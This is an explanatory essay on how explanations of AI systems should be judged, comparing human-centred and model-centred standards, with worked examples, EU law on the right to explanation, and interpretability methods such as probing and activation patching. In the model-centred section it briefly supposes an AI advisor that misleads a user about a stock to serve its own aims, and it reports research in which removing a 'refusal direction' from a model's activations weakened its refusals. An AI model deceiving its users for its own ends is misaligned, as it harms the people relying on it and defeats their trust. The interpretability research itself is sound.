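# Human-centred and model-centred standards for explaining the behaviour of AI systems

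## What an explanation of an AI system is, and two ways to judge one

An explanation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an account of why the system produced a particular output, or of how it works. Lenders, doctors and courts use AI systems in decisions about loans, diagnoses and jail sentences, and the people affected often want reasons, which the law sometimes entitles them to. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces part of the demand for explanations to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and the European Union's data protection regulation. Engineers also want explanations, mostly to find faults. Researchers disagree about what makes an explanation good. Some judge it by whether it enables a person to understand the system, and others by whether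 it matches what the system computes, even if nobody can follow the explanation.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on, usually after a small adjustment such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The weights stay the same from one use to the next, but the numbers the units compute, called activations, change with every input. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a large neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text.

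To train a neural network, developers start with random weights, run the network on many examples, and use a program to adjust each weight slightly to improve the outputs. They repeat this until the network does its task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the result as grown rather than built. Nobody planned how the network would do its task, so there is no plan to look up afterwards.

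### Having every weight and still not understanding

Researchers who study a neural network are in some ways better placed than any natural scientist. They can read every weight, repeat any run exactly, and change any activation by any amount. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that these researchers may still have no idea how the network gets its answers.

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, borrows an illustration of this from the physicist Steven Weinberg. If a computer could follow every molecule in a glass of water, it would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and a reader would have no obvious way to find the turbulence or the temperature in it. A list of several billion weights presents much the same problem. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes the difficulty as one of form, since the information that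 produces the output is all there, but not necessarily as reasons that a person, however skilled, could understand.

Humphreys also supplied the usual definition of the condition. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is *essentially* opaque to that agent if the agent's nature makes such knowledge impossible. (Humphreys used the idea in a wider argument that human abilities should no longer be the measure of scientific knowledge.)

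Opacity in this sense is always relative to someone. In Humphreys's example of a mathematical proof, one reader needs a certain step to see why the theorem holds, while another finds it too trivial to mention. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* distinguishes two sources of this relativity. Individuals differ in what they already know and what they want from a system, so different elements are relevant to them. Populations of agents also differ in how much information they can process, and of what kind, so a computation might be essentially opaque to human beings but not to another machine.

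Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies Humphreys's notion of opacity to current language models and finds that neither their users nor their engineers can follow the steps to an output as they happen. A reader objected that televisions, refrigerators and X-ray machines must then be opaque as well. Schliesser answered that it depends on the circumstances, because opacity is relative to the agent responsible. That seems right. A refrigerator is opaque to most owners, which matters little so long as it is not opaque to the people who repair it, but language models are opaque to specialists too.

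### One choice, two programs

Suppose a system helps people choose between flats. It rates each flat from 0 to 1 on size, light and quiet, and gives these attributes weights of 50, 30 and 20. Flat A has ratings of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, and Flat B has ratings of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4.

| | Size | Light | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 40 | 9 | 10 | 59 |
| Flat B | 25 | 27 | 8 | 60 |
| A minus B | 15 | −18 | 2 | −1 |

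The system picks B, and a buyer asks why. There are at least three things she might want to have explained.

She might be asking about this one decision. If so, "B has more light" is a decent answer. It is true, and light did make the difference, because B would have scored 57 and lost if its light rating had been 0.8 instead of 0.9. The answer is also useful. If she works nights and sleeps through the day, she now knows to overrule the system.

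She might instead want the general pattern, so that she can guess how the system will evaluate the next flat. For that she needs to know how the attributes trade off, which the single decision does not show. For example, a lead of 0.5 in light might make up for a deficit of 0.3 in size.

Or she might want to know about the internal process, the steps by which the machine gets from six ratings to a choice. Phillips and colleagues make a similar distinction between explaining a system's output and explaining its process, although their "process" also includes the system's design, documentation and data. Creel divides knowledge of the process further, into knowing which algorithm a program follows, how the code carries out that algorithm, and what happened in one particular run on particular data and hardware. Knowing one of these does not guarantee knowing the others.

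The internal process is where the trouble starts, because the table is compatible with more than one. Consider two programs. Program P goes attribute by attribute. It works down the columns, finds that A is ahead by 15 on size, behind by 18 on light and ahead by 2 on quiet, adds these up to −1, and picks B because the result is negative. Program Q works along the rows. It totals flat A, totals flat B, compares 59 with 60, and picks B. The two programs will make the same choice for every pair of flats anyone could ever show them, since subtracting two weighted sums gives the same result as adding up the weighted differences:

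(50a₁ + 30a₂ + 20a₃) − (50b₁ + 30b₂ + 20b₃) = 50(a₁ − b₁) + 30(a₂ − b₂) + 20(a₃ − b₃)

The pair comes from the psychology of choice. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) described "horizontal" and "vertical" ways of weighing options. He suggested that people tend to use the horizontal way when they see the options one at a time, as when each candidate gives a speech on every issue, and the vertical way when they see the attributes one at a time, as when candidates debate issue by issue. He also showed that the two ways fit the same choices only if differences count in proportion to their size.

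The explanation "B has more light" fits P and Q equally well. "It worked out a total for each flat and took the higher one" fits only Q, because P never computes the totals 59 and 60.

The difference probably doesn't matter to the buyer, but it matters to someone who has to modify the program. If an engineer replaces Q's total for flat A with 61, Q will switch to A, but P has no such total to replace. Or an engineer might set P to ignore any difference of 2 points or less, a natural change to a program that works by differences. P will then report a tie between B and a third flat with ratings of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5. An engineer who had mistaken P for Q would not expect this tie, because Q puts the third flat ahead of B by 62 to 60.

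### Faithfulness and plausibility

The difference between the two explanations is usually described in terms of *plausibility* and *faithfulness*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to the people who receive it. Faithfulness is how closely it matches the process that produced the model's behaviour. Researchers on language processing already used both words, often without distinguishing them, when Jacovi and Goldberg insisted on the contrast in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right.

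Jacovi and Goldberg were worried about how explanations are used in practice, such as when a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may then be the worst case. Asking people to rate explanations for faithfulness would not help, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such ratings measure plausibility instead.

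They go further and argue that an explanation's usefulness does not show that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights the words it supposedly relied on, but actually highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with the highlights than without them, because they would learn to trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer. The case is contrived, but it is a problem for measuring understanding by how well people perform.

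Faithfulness has problems too. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the field's testing relied on an unstated assumption, which they described but did not defend, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method that explains two identically behaving models differently must be unfaithful, so a method that correctly distinguished program P from program Q would fail the test.

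Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this by distinguishing two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it leads to the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. The story about totals has perfect behavioural faithfulness to P but is explanatorily unfaithful. Explanatory faithfulness, the stricter kind, is the one that matters for the rest of the dispute.

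Real networks behave like P and Q more often than one might expect. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared training runs of one language model that differed only in their random starting point. They looked for the smallest set of attention heads (components that carry information from one place in a text to another) that was enough to carry the answer to a task. They tested this with an intervention, a deliberate change to a model's activations, in which they swapped in the activations from a different input and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. One run needed a single head and another needed five, although the two runs had similar accuracy, at 99% and 97%.

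He and colleagues also proved that in some cases behaviour carries no evidence about which of two systems produced it. They built a small network whose units feed back into one another and a simple chain with no feedback, and both respond identically to every input at a set delay. No number of tests on those inputs and outputs can tell the two apart, but recording from one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

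A further complication is that "the process" is not a single thing. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours, where sums wrap around just as 10 plus 3 makes 1 on a 12-hour clock. The networks generally placed the numbers around a circle. Some then added the two angles, as one does when reading a clock. Others took the point halfway between the two numbers and worked out which slice of the circle it fell in. Zhong and colleagues treated these as different algorithms and had good evidence. In one network, the slice formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the output scores, while the angle formula accounted for about 75%.

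McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, studied both kinds of network and found that they use the same algorithm. In their account, each group of units narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network outputs the number common to these sets. The angles and slices are two ways to do this, much as programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures.

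The two papers need not conflict. P and Q are different programs, but both take a weighted sum and choose the better flat, so a description at that level is faithful to both. A demand for faithfulness must therefore specify a level of detail, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this choice depends on what the person asking wants to do. The need to choose a level also helps explain why there is still no settled way to measure faithfulness, even though every activation can be inspected. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes a range of indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had already thought that strictly faithful explanations would probably never be found, and asked for faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree.

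### Two standards and three positions

This leads to two standards for judging explanations. Under the *human-centred standard*, an explanation is good to the extent that it gives its audience understanding they can use. Under the *model-centred standard*, it is good to the extent that it matches what the model computes, whether or not a person can follow it.

The model-centred standard makes faithfulness the goal. The human-centred standard requires more than plausibility, though critics sometimes equate the two. Plausibility is just the easiest part of it to measure. A buyer who finds an explanation convincing but comes away with a false idea of what the system will do next has not gained understanding she can use.

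Phillips and colleagues, writing for NIST, want explanations to meet both standards. Explanations should be "meaningful", so that the intended recipient understands them, and have "explanation accuracy", so that they correctly reflect how the system produced its output. They admit that the two standards conflict, since a detailed account may be accurate but useless to most of its readers, while a short, clear one may leave out much of what the system does. The dispute is over which standard should take priority.

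People who hold the human-centred standard will accept "B has more light" as an explanation, at least for the buyer. People who hold the model-centred standard will object that it leaves open whether P or Q is running. A third position, based on how people treat each other, is that machines should explain themselves as well as people do and no better. If a friend picked flat B and said it had more light, the buyer would hardly ask whether the friend had compared the flats room by room or formed an overall impression of each. The main argument for this position, the *double standard argument*, is that human decision-makers are opaque too, so it is wrong to ask for more transparency from machines than from people.

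The disagreement is partly philosophical, about what understanding is and whether something can count as an explanation when nobody understands it. It is also partly factual. If the explanations people like usually describe the model correctly, the human-centred standard sacrifices little accuracy. The case for the third position depends on how accurately people and language models can report the reasons for their own choices, which experimenters have tested by having both choose between homes. If models rely on distinctions for which people have no concepts, the most faithful account of a model may be one that nobody can understand, and anyone who still wanted it would need another way to check it.

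## The case for explanations fitted to people

Supporters of the human-centred standard argue that people give explanations to other people, usually because someone has asked and wants to use the answer. The buyer who asks why the system picked flat B is deciding whether to accept its choice. An explanation that doesn't help her decide has failed her, however closely it matches the program. Liao and Varshney's *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2022) locates explainability in "the perception and reception of the person receiving the explanation" and not in the model.

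### What people want when they ask why

Much of the evidence for this view comes from outside computer science. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, when philosophers had worked on the question for millennia and psychologists for decades. He surveyed more than 250 publications and drew four findings from them. (With colleagues he made the same complaint less politely in *Explainable AI* (2017), which has a subtitle about inmates running the asylum. The inmates are the experts, who understand the models best but are in a poor position to judge what a layperson can use.)

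People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they mention only the one. Miller calls the unmentioned alternative the foil. A buyer who expected flat A and asks "why B?" wants to hear about the light. A buyer who expected the system to reject both flats needs a different answer to the same words. Knowing the foil also makes explaining easier. *Explainable AI* adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that the explainer then only has to find the difference between two cases, not every cause of either. If the system also rated flats on two hundred other attributes, and A and B were equal on all of them, the answer could leave those attributes out.

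People rarely expect an explanation to include every cause. They pick one or two from a possibly infinite number, and Miller says the selection is biased. The influences he reviews include how abnormal a cause is and whether anyone could have controlled it.

People also find causes more satisfying than probabilities. "Eight out of ten buyers like you chose the brighter flat" might be true, but it leaves the buyer wondering why the others chose it. Miller holds that a statistical generalisation is an unsatisfying explanation unless it comes with a cause.

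The remaining finding is that explaining is social. People usually explain things in conversation, and they fit what they say to what they think the other person already believes. An estate agent who has just watched the buyer measure both living rooms will not tell her that A is bigger.

These findings describe human habits and don't by themselves show that machines should cater to them. Miller argues that if a system has to explain its decisions to people, the way people explain things to each other is a good place to start, especially since people attribute human traits to artificial agents and so expect explanations in the same terms. A system that listed every cause would mostly produce explanations too long for people to finish reading. That is a reason for systems to select causes as people do, even though the selection is biased and one could object that engineers shouldn't copy it.

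### Explainable to whom?

Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, think that discussions of explainable AI leave out the question "explainable to whom?" A self-driving car's engineer and its passenger need different explanations. Liao and Varshney list, as audiences for explanations, developers who want to find faults, managers deciding whether to adopt a system, professionals who use it to make decisions, people affected by those decisions, and regulators. They consider even this list too coarse. A doctor might want an overview of a risk-scoring system when she starts using it, and the reasons for a patient's score when treating that patient.

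They also use the variety of purposes to defend approximate explanations. Someone diagnosing a fault may need the full chain of causes, while someone who only wants to predict the system's next output may do well with a rough rule that takes less effort. When a person and a model have access to very different information, an approximation can work as a translation between them. Liao and Varshney add that developers are responsible for finding out where such approximations go wrong and telling people.

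Ehsan and Riedl went further than most in fitting explanations to people. Using an AI agent that plays *Frogger*, a video game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river, they developed a method they call rationale generation. It aims to produce the sentence a person might have said if they had made the same move. They had 60 people play the game and explain each action aloud, which gave them over 2,000 pairs of actions and explanations. They then trained a neural network of the kind used for translation to turn the state of the game and the agent's action into a sentence.

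One version of the explanation generator had access only to the area the agent itself used, a seven-by-seven square of cells around the frog. The other had access to the whole screen, so its sentences could mention things that had played no part in the agent's decision. People who watched videos of the agent could tell the two styles apart without knowing how they had been produced. Where the context allowed, they preferred the more detailed rationales, which helped them form a stable picture of how the agent behaves.

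Ehsan and Riedl are open about the price, which is that the method gives up an accurate view of the agent's decision-making in return for speed. It is a real price even by the human-centred standard. A viewer who hears about a truck that the agent can't detect may expect the agent to avoid that truck, and will be wrong. (How often explanations that satisfy people turn out to be incorrect is a question for experiments.)

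### The smallest change that would have mattered

Counterfactual explanation is the method that fits Miller's account most directly. It tells people how the input would have had to differ to change the outcome. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) takes its definition from Wachter and colleagues, who proposed such explanations for people affected by algorithmic decisions. It also notes that they fit Miller's principles well, especially because they are contrastive.

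Let x be the actual input, f the system, and y′ the outcome the person had hoped for. The explanation is the altered input x* that solves

x* = argmin d(x, x′), over all x′ for which f(x′) = y′

Here x* is the altered input closest to the actual input, under some distance measure d, among all the altered inputs x′ that would have produced the hoped-for outcome. For a complicated model, a program has to search for x* by altering the input, rerunning the model and keeping the closest alteration that produces this outcome.

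For the flats, arithmetic shows what change to A's three ratings would make it win if B stays at 60 points. A has 59 points, so it needs slightly more than one extra point. Quiet has a weight of 20, so raising the quiet rating by 0.05 adds exactly one point. A therefore ties with B at a quiet rating of 0.55 and wins above that. The buyer can then be told that A would have won if it had been a little quieter, which is a short, true and contrastive explanation.

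But a change smaller than 0.05 would also make A win. Size has a weight of 50, so raising its rating by about 0.02, to just above 0.82, would be enough. If all three ratings may vary and d simply adds up the changes, the formula gives size as the answer. It gives quiet only if the program is set to change nothing else, perhaps because the buyer could fit better windows but can't move the walls. Somebody has to decide which changes to allow and how to compare them, and on the human-centred view the buyer's situation should determine those choices.

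The method also needs inputs that mean something to people. *Semantics and explanation* is mainly about why counterfactual explanations produce adversarial examples in deep neural networks. These are inputs with changes that alter the output but are too slight for people to care about or even notice. If someone asks why a network classified a photograph of a bus as a lorry, a copy with a few hundred faintly different pixels is a poor answer, although it may satisfy the formula.

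### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Feature attribution, the other common approach, gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a popular technique that Liao and Varshney describe, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of the input and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights are the explanation. For the score of a single flat, LIME would recover the weights 50, 30 and 20, because the system already is a weighted sum. For a neural network, the fit is good only near the original input.

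SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members according to what each one added. In the flat example the attributes are the team. Start with flat A and turn it into flat B by replacing one rating at a time. Write v(S) for the score of a hybrid flat that has B's ratings on the attributes in the set S and A's ratings on the rest. The contribution of attribute i is then

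φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of attributes, |S| is the number of attributes in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in score from replacing attribute i after those in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the attributes in S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change that attribute i makes, over every order in which one could replace the ratings.

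Replacing size first lowers the score from 59 to 44. Replacing light then raises it to 62, and replacing quiet lowers it to 60. Size therefore contributes −15, light +18 and quiet −2, which add up to B's one-point lead. Any other order gives the same contributions, because in a weighted sum the effect of one rating doesn't depend on the others.

The averaging matters when attributes interact. Suppose the system also awards a bonus of 6 points to any flat with a size rating of at least 0.7 and a light rating of at least 0.8. Neither flat qualifies, so the totals are still 59 and 60, but a hybrid with A's size and B's light does. Light now adds 24 points in the orders where it comes before size and 18 in the others, so its contribution rises to +21, and size's falls to −18. The contributions still sum to 1. The buyer will hear that light was worth 21 points, three of which come from a bonus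 that neither flat received. The formula is working as intended, but it is hard to see how she should use this information.

Counterfactuals and Shapley values can be computed from a system's inputs and outputs alone, so they are the same for program P and program Q. Someone who holds the human-centred standard can accept this, at least when the explanation is for the buyer.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

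European law has moved some way towards this view. Case C-203/22 began when a mobile phone operator in Austria, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled CK to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but she and Dun & Bradstreet disagreed about what that meant. An expert for the Austrian court thought it included the mathematical formula behind the score and the value the firm had given her on each factor.

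In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice based its reasoning on the purpose of the information. The GDPR lets people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for it. CK therefore had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither the "mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The firm also could not plead that its system was too complicated to explain. The judges suggested that the Austrian court might find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation.

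Because of the word "actually", an account that CK understood perfectly but that described some other procedure would not satisfy the Court. The judgment thus applies the human-centred standard to the explanation's form but still requires its content to be faithful to the procedure used. It is unclear how strict this requirement is, since the same counterfactual can be true of two systems that follow different procedures.

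Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of individual decisions. A person may ask the organisation that made a decision for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system from a list annexed to the Act, which includes systems for credit scoring, recruitment and marking exams. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article's wording does not require an account of the system's internal steps.

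In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) interpret Article 86 as somewhat wider than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. In their view, it covers any use of a system's output that could substantially influence the result, even if a person made the final decision. But the article applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right.

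It is unclear when people can start using Article 86. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, a timeline with updates to October 2026). The amendment of July 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026) does not change Article 86 or its date, but it postpones the main rules on the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, including the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Article 86 is therefore formally in force, but the rules defining the category it depends on are not, so it is uncertain whether anyone can rely on it before December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that keeps its old scoring program might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it might still owe one under the GDPR.

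### One decision, many audiences

If the quality of an explanation depends on who receives it, a single decision may need a different explanation for each audience. That could make the standard unworkable, because no single paragraph will suit both a data scientist and a first-time borrower, and a bank cannot interview every applicant to tailor its explanations.

Differences in expertise look manageable. Liao and Varshney report research in which they interviewed 20 designers about 16 applications of machine learning and collected more than 50 questions that users ask. The questions fell into nine categories, such as why the system made this prediction, why it did not make another, what would have to change to get another, and how well the system performs in general. Each category has suitable methods, such as feature attribution for "why" and counterfactuals for "what would have to change".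 A design team can find out which questions its audience has and prepare for those. The evidence is second-hand, because designers supplied the questions on their users' behalf, but it suggests that users' questions vary less than their knowledge does.

People also have different kinds of expertise. Liao and Varshney cite work by Suresh and colleagues that separates knowledge of machine learning from knowledge of the subject of the decision. A doctor may know little about machine learning, but an explanation for her can still assume a great deal of medical knowledge.

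Fitting explanations to culture is harder. Miller reports that people pick out causes that seem abnormal to them. If ideas of what is normal differ from place to place, an explanation of the same decision may need to cite different causes in different places. A buyer from a very hot country might expect a bright flat to overheat, and so take "B has more light" as a point against B. How far Miller's four findings hold across cultures is an empirical question, and a designer would be rash to assume the answer.

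The judges in CK's case faced a small version of this problem. The GDPR is equally binding in all the EU's languages, but the word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in Dutch and Portuguese and to "important" in Spanish and Polish, while the English and German words suggest that the information is both intelligible and of some value. The Court of Justice decided that the meanings complement each other, so the information should meet all of them. Explanations can follow this example only up to a point, because one that covers everyone's concerns soon stops being concise. Conversation is probably a better solution, because a buyer who can ask "but doesn't that make it hot?" will get what she needs without anyone having to predict the question.

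### Explanations that suit the explainer

Someone who can fit an explanation to its audience can also fit it to their own interests. A was one point short, and a little more size, light or quiet would have been enough. A salesman of soundproof windows will truthfully tell the buyer that a little more quiet would have been enough. Similarly, a lender can choose from many correct counterfactuals one that leaves out a factor it would rather not discuss. People don't expect a complete list of causes, so they are unlikely to notice the omission.

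CK's case shows that explanations can be worse than selective: they can be false. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her, including a score, indicated very good credit standing. Yet the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month. The Austrian court saw clear signs that the firm's information was contrary to the facts. It worried that if people couldn't check such information, any company could give them false information and the right would be worthless. The court's expert wanted the firm to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could compare them with her own.

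A supporter of the human-centred standard can reply that a misleading explanation fails that standard. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, makes this argument about Article 86, insisting that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. The reply is correct but not much help to CK, who had no way to tell a misleading explanation from an honest one. Ehsan and Riedl recommend that designers examine the values they unknowingly build into their systems and involve the people affected in the design. That should help against unconscious bias, but it would do little to stop a company from deliberately leaving things out.

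A better safeguard is to let someone else see more than the customer does. The Court of Justice held that if the assessment behind the refusal differed from the result CK received, the firm had to explain the difference to her. It also held that a firm claiming trade secrecy must show the material to a supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the customer may see. The customer would get an explanation she can read, and an official could test it. But the official would test it by comparing it with what the system did, which is a test of faithfulness.

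## The case for explanations fitted to the model

Supporters of the model-centred standard hold that an official checking a lender's explanation needs to compare it with the computation that produced the system's output. The explanation is correct if it accurately describes the steps the system took, whether or not the customer finds it clear.

The difference matters most when people have reason to distrust the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi imagine an AI system that advises someone to buy a certain stock. Even if its earlier tips were good and its stated reasons are convincing, the system could now be misleading the user to serve its own aims. Finding out would require knowing how the system arrived at the advice.

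They also point out that a model has too many possible inputs for anyone to examine them all. An explanation based only on behaviour has to leave out most of them or group them together, so it is a poor guide to unfamiliar cases. For example, programs P and Q agree about every pair of flats until an engineer changes one of them.

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Mechanistic interpretability pursues the model-centred standard most directly, as its researchers try to work out the algorithms that networks have learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour, namely the computations it performs on its learned features. In their view, researchers should extract this "ur-explanation" rather than compose a story that happens to fit.

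They set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must be about the model itself, not the larger product around it, which may include search tools or several models working together. It must be *ontic*, meaning that the things it mentions really exist. An account in which the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed a pen off the desk fails because there is no aether. The explanation must also be causal and go step by step without gaps. "All metals expand when heated" is not enough to explain why a rod got longer, but "its atoms vibrate more and so sit further apart" is. Finally, it must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could show it to be wrong.

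These conditions exclude many explanations that serve the buyer well. Counterfactuals and Shapley values relate outputs to inputs and leave out everything in between. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think such explanations have some value but serve a different purpose.

The measure of success is explanatory faithfulness, which requires an explanation to match the model's activations at every layer as well as its output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it over a chosen range of inputs.

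A complete record of the calculation for a given input, with every multiplication written out, always passes this test. It even amounts to a formal proof that the network gives a particular output for that input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still call it a poor explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Their objection is partly a concession to the human-centred standard, but there is another reason to want something shorter. The record covers a single input, and they most want to explain how a network handles inputs it has never processed. Such an explanation has to identify what many runs have in common.

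### Reading the activations

Researchers disagree about which parts of a network to treat as meaningful. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) lists single neurons (the units of a network), directions across many neurons, learned features and whole circuits. It treats these as descriptions of the same computation at different scales.

The simplest way to look for a feature is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To find out whether a model registers that a statement is true, researchers label a set of statements true or false, run the model on them and record the activations h at some layer. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations carry information about truth.

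A program can hold information without using it. Suppose program P keeps the six ratings in memory while it works. A probe trained on that memory could recover flat A's total perfectly, because a probe can learn a weighted sum like 50a₁ + 30a₂ + 20a₃, even though P never computes the total. For this reason Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a stricter definition from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property. To test for misrepresentation, a researcher copies activations from an input that has the property into a run on one that lacks it, and sees whether the model now treats the second input as if it had the property.

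At least one property has proved useful when tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which researchers found a direction in a model's activations associated with refusing requests. When they removed it, the model refused much less often, and when they added it, the model refused more.

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find features without labels. Single neurons are often hard to interpret, partly because a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns d₁, d₂, … and rewrites the model's activations x as a sum of a few of them:

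x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ, with nearly all the f's equal to zero

Training adjusts the dictionary so that the sum is close to x while most of the f's are zero. A researcher then reads the texts for which a particular f is large, looks for what they have in common, and names the pattern. The name is a guess, which the researcher needs to test by intervention like any other.

Pierucci and colleagues also describe a newer method, the natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into a description in ordinary language and then rebuilds the activations from that description. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the more information the description has preserved. A description that merely sounded right should do badly on this test, so the method comes closer to measuring faithfulness than asking people for their opinion.

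### Swapping activations between runs

The most common way to test what a model uses is *activation patching*, which replaces activations in one run with those from another and lets the rest of the computation continue as usual. This is the kind of swap He and colleagues used to find out which attention heads mattered.

Program Q shows how this works. Suppose that in an earlier run Q evaluated a flat C with ratings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and stored a total of 70 for it. We now run Q on A and B, and as soon as it has stored 59 as A's total, we replace the 59 with the 70. Q then compares 70 with 60 and picks A. The ratings of A and B have not changed, so the stored total must be part of what causes the choice.

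Nobody can do this to P, because it stores differences instead of totals. When P compares C with B, its difference for light is −9. If an engineer replaces the −18 in the run on A and B with this −9, the sum becomes 15 − 9 + 2 = 8, and P picks A. This swap is impossible in Q, which stores no difference for light. Patching therefore distinguishes P from Q, even though they give the same answer on every ordinary run.

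Researchers can patch many components in turn to look for a *circuit*, a small part of the network that accounts for most of its performance on some task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic method that repeatedly removes the connection with the smallest measured effect on the output. The paper also explains that patching can go in two directions. Putting activations from an altered input into a normal run tests whether a component is necessary, while restoring a normal activation in a run on the altered input tests whether it is sufficient.

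Patching can change a language model's answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested this with riddles that have a hidden middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz chose 12 neurons that seemed to matter, recorded their activations while the model answered the easier question about the country, and copied them into the run on the full riddle. The model then answered "France" instead of "Paris". Across three small models, the answer changed to the middle step in 26 of 32 cases, and copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect. Part of the effect was disruption, though, because activations from an unrelated riddle also weakened the right answer considerably.

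The result can depend greatly on what a researcher puts in place of the original activation. In another experiment, on multiple-choice questions about capital cities, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero. The model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. When Yavuz instead gave the 12 neurons their values from questions about other capitals, the preference hardly changed, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on these neurons whichever capital the question was about. From the first result alone, many researchers would have concluded that the neurons help to recall the capital.

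### Causal abstraction and its score

Patching tests one component at a time, and causal abstraction extends it to test a whole description of an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat such a description as a small causal model, with variables and rules for how each variable depends on others. A translation specifies which activations in the network correspond to each variable. If changing a variable in the description always has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network, the description is a causal abstraction of the network.

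In practice researchers test a sample of swaps. They take two inputs, work out what the description predicts for the first input if one variable has its value from the second, and make the corresponding swap in the network. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is

score = number of swaps for which the description predicts the network's output ÷ number of swaps tried

The description "it works out a total for each flat and takes the higher one" scores 100% on Q. To apply it to P, someone first has to decide which of P's numbers is A's total, and none really fits. Someone who chose the difference in size would still predict some swaps correctly, because there are only two possible answers. On tasks like this, a score of about 50% is no better than guessing.

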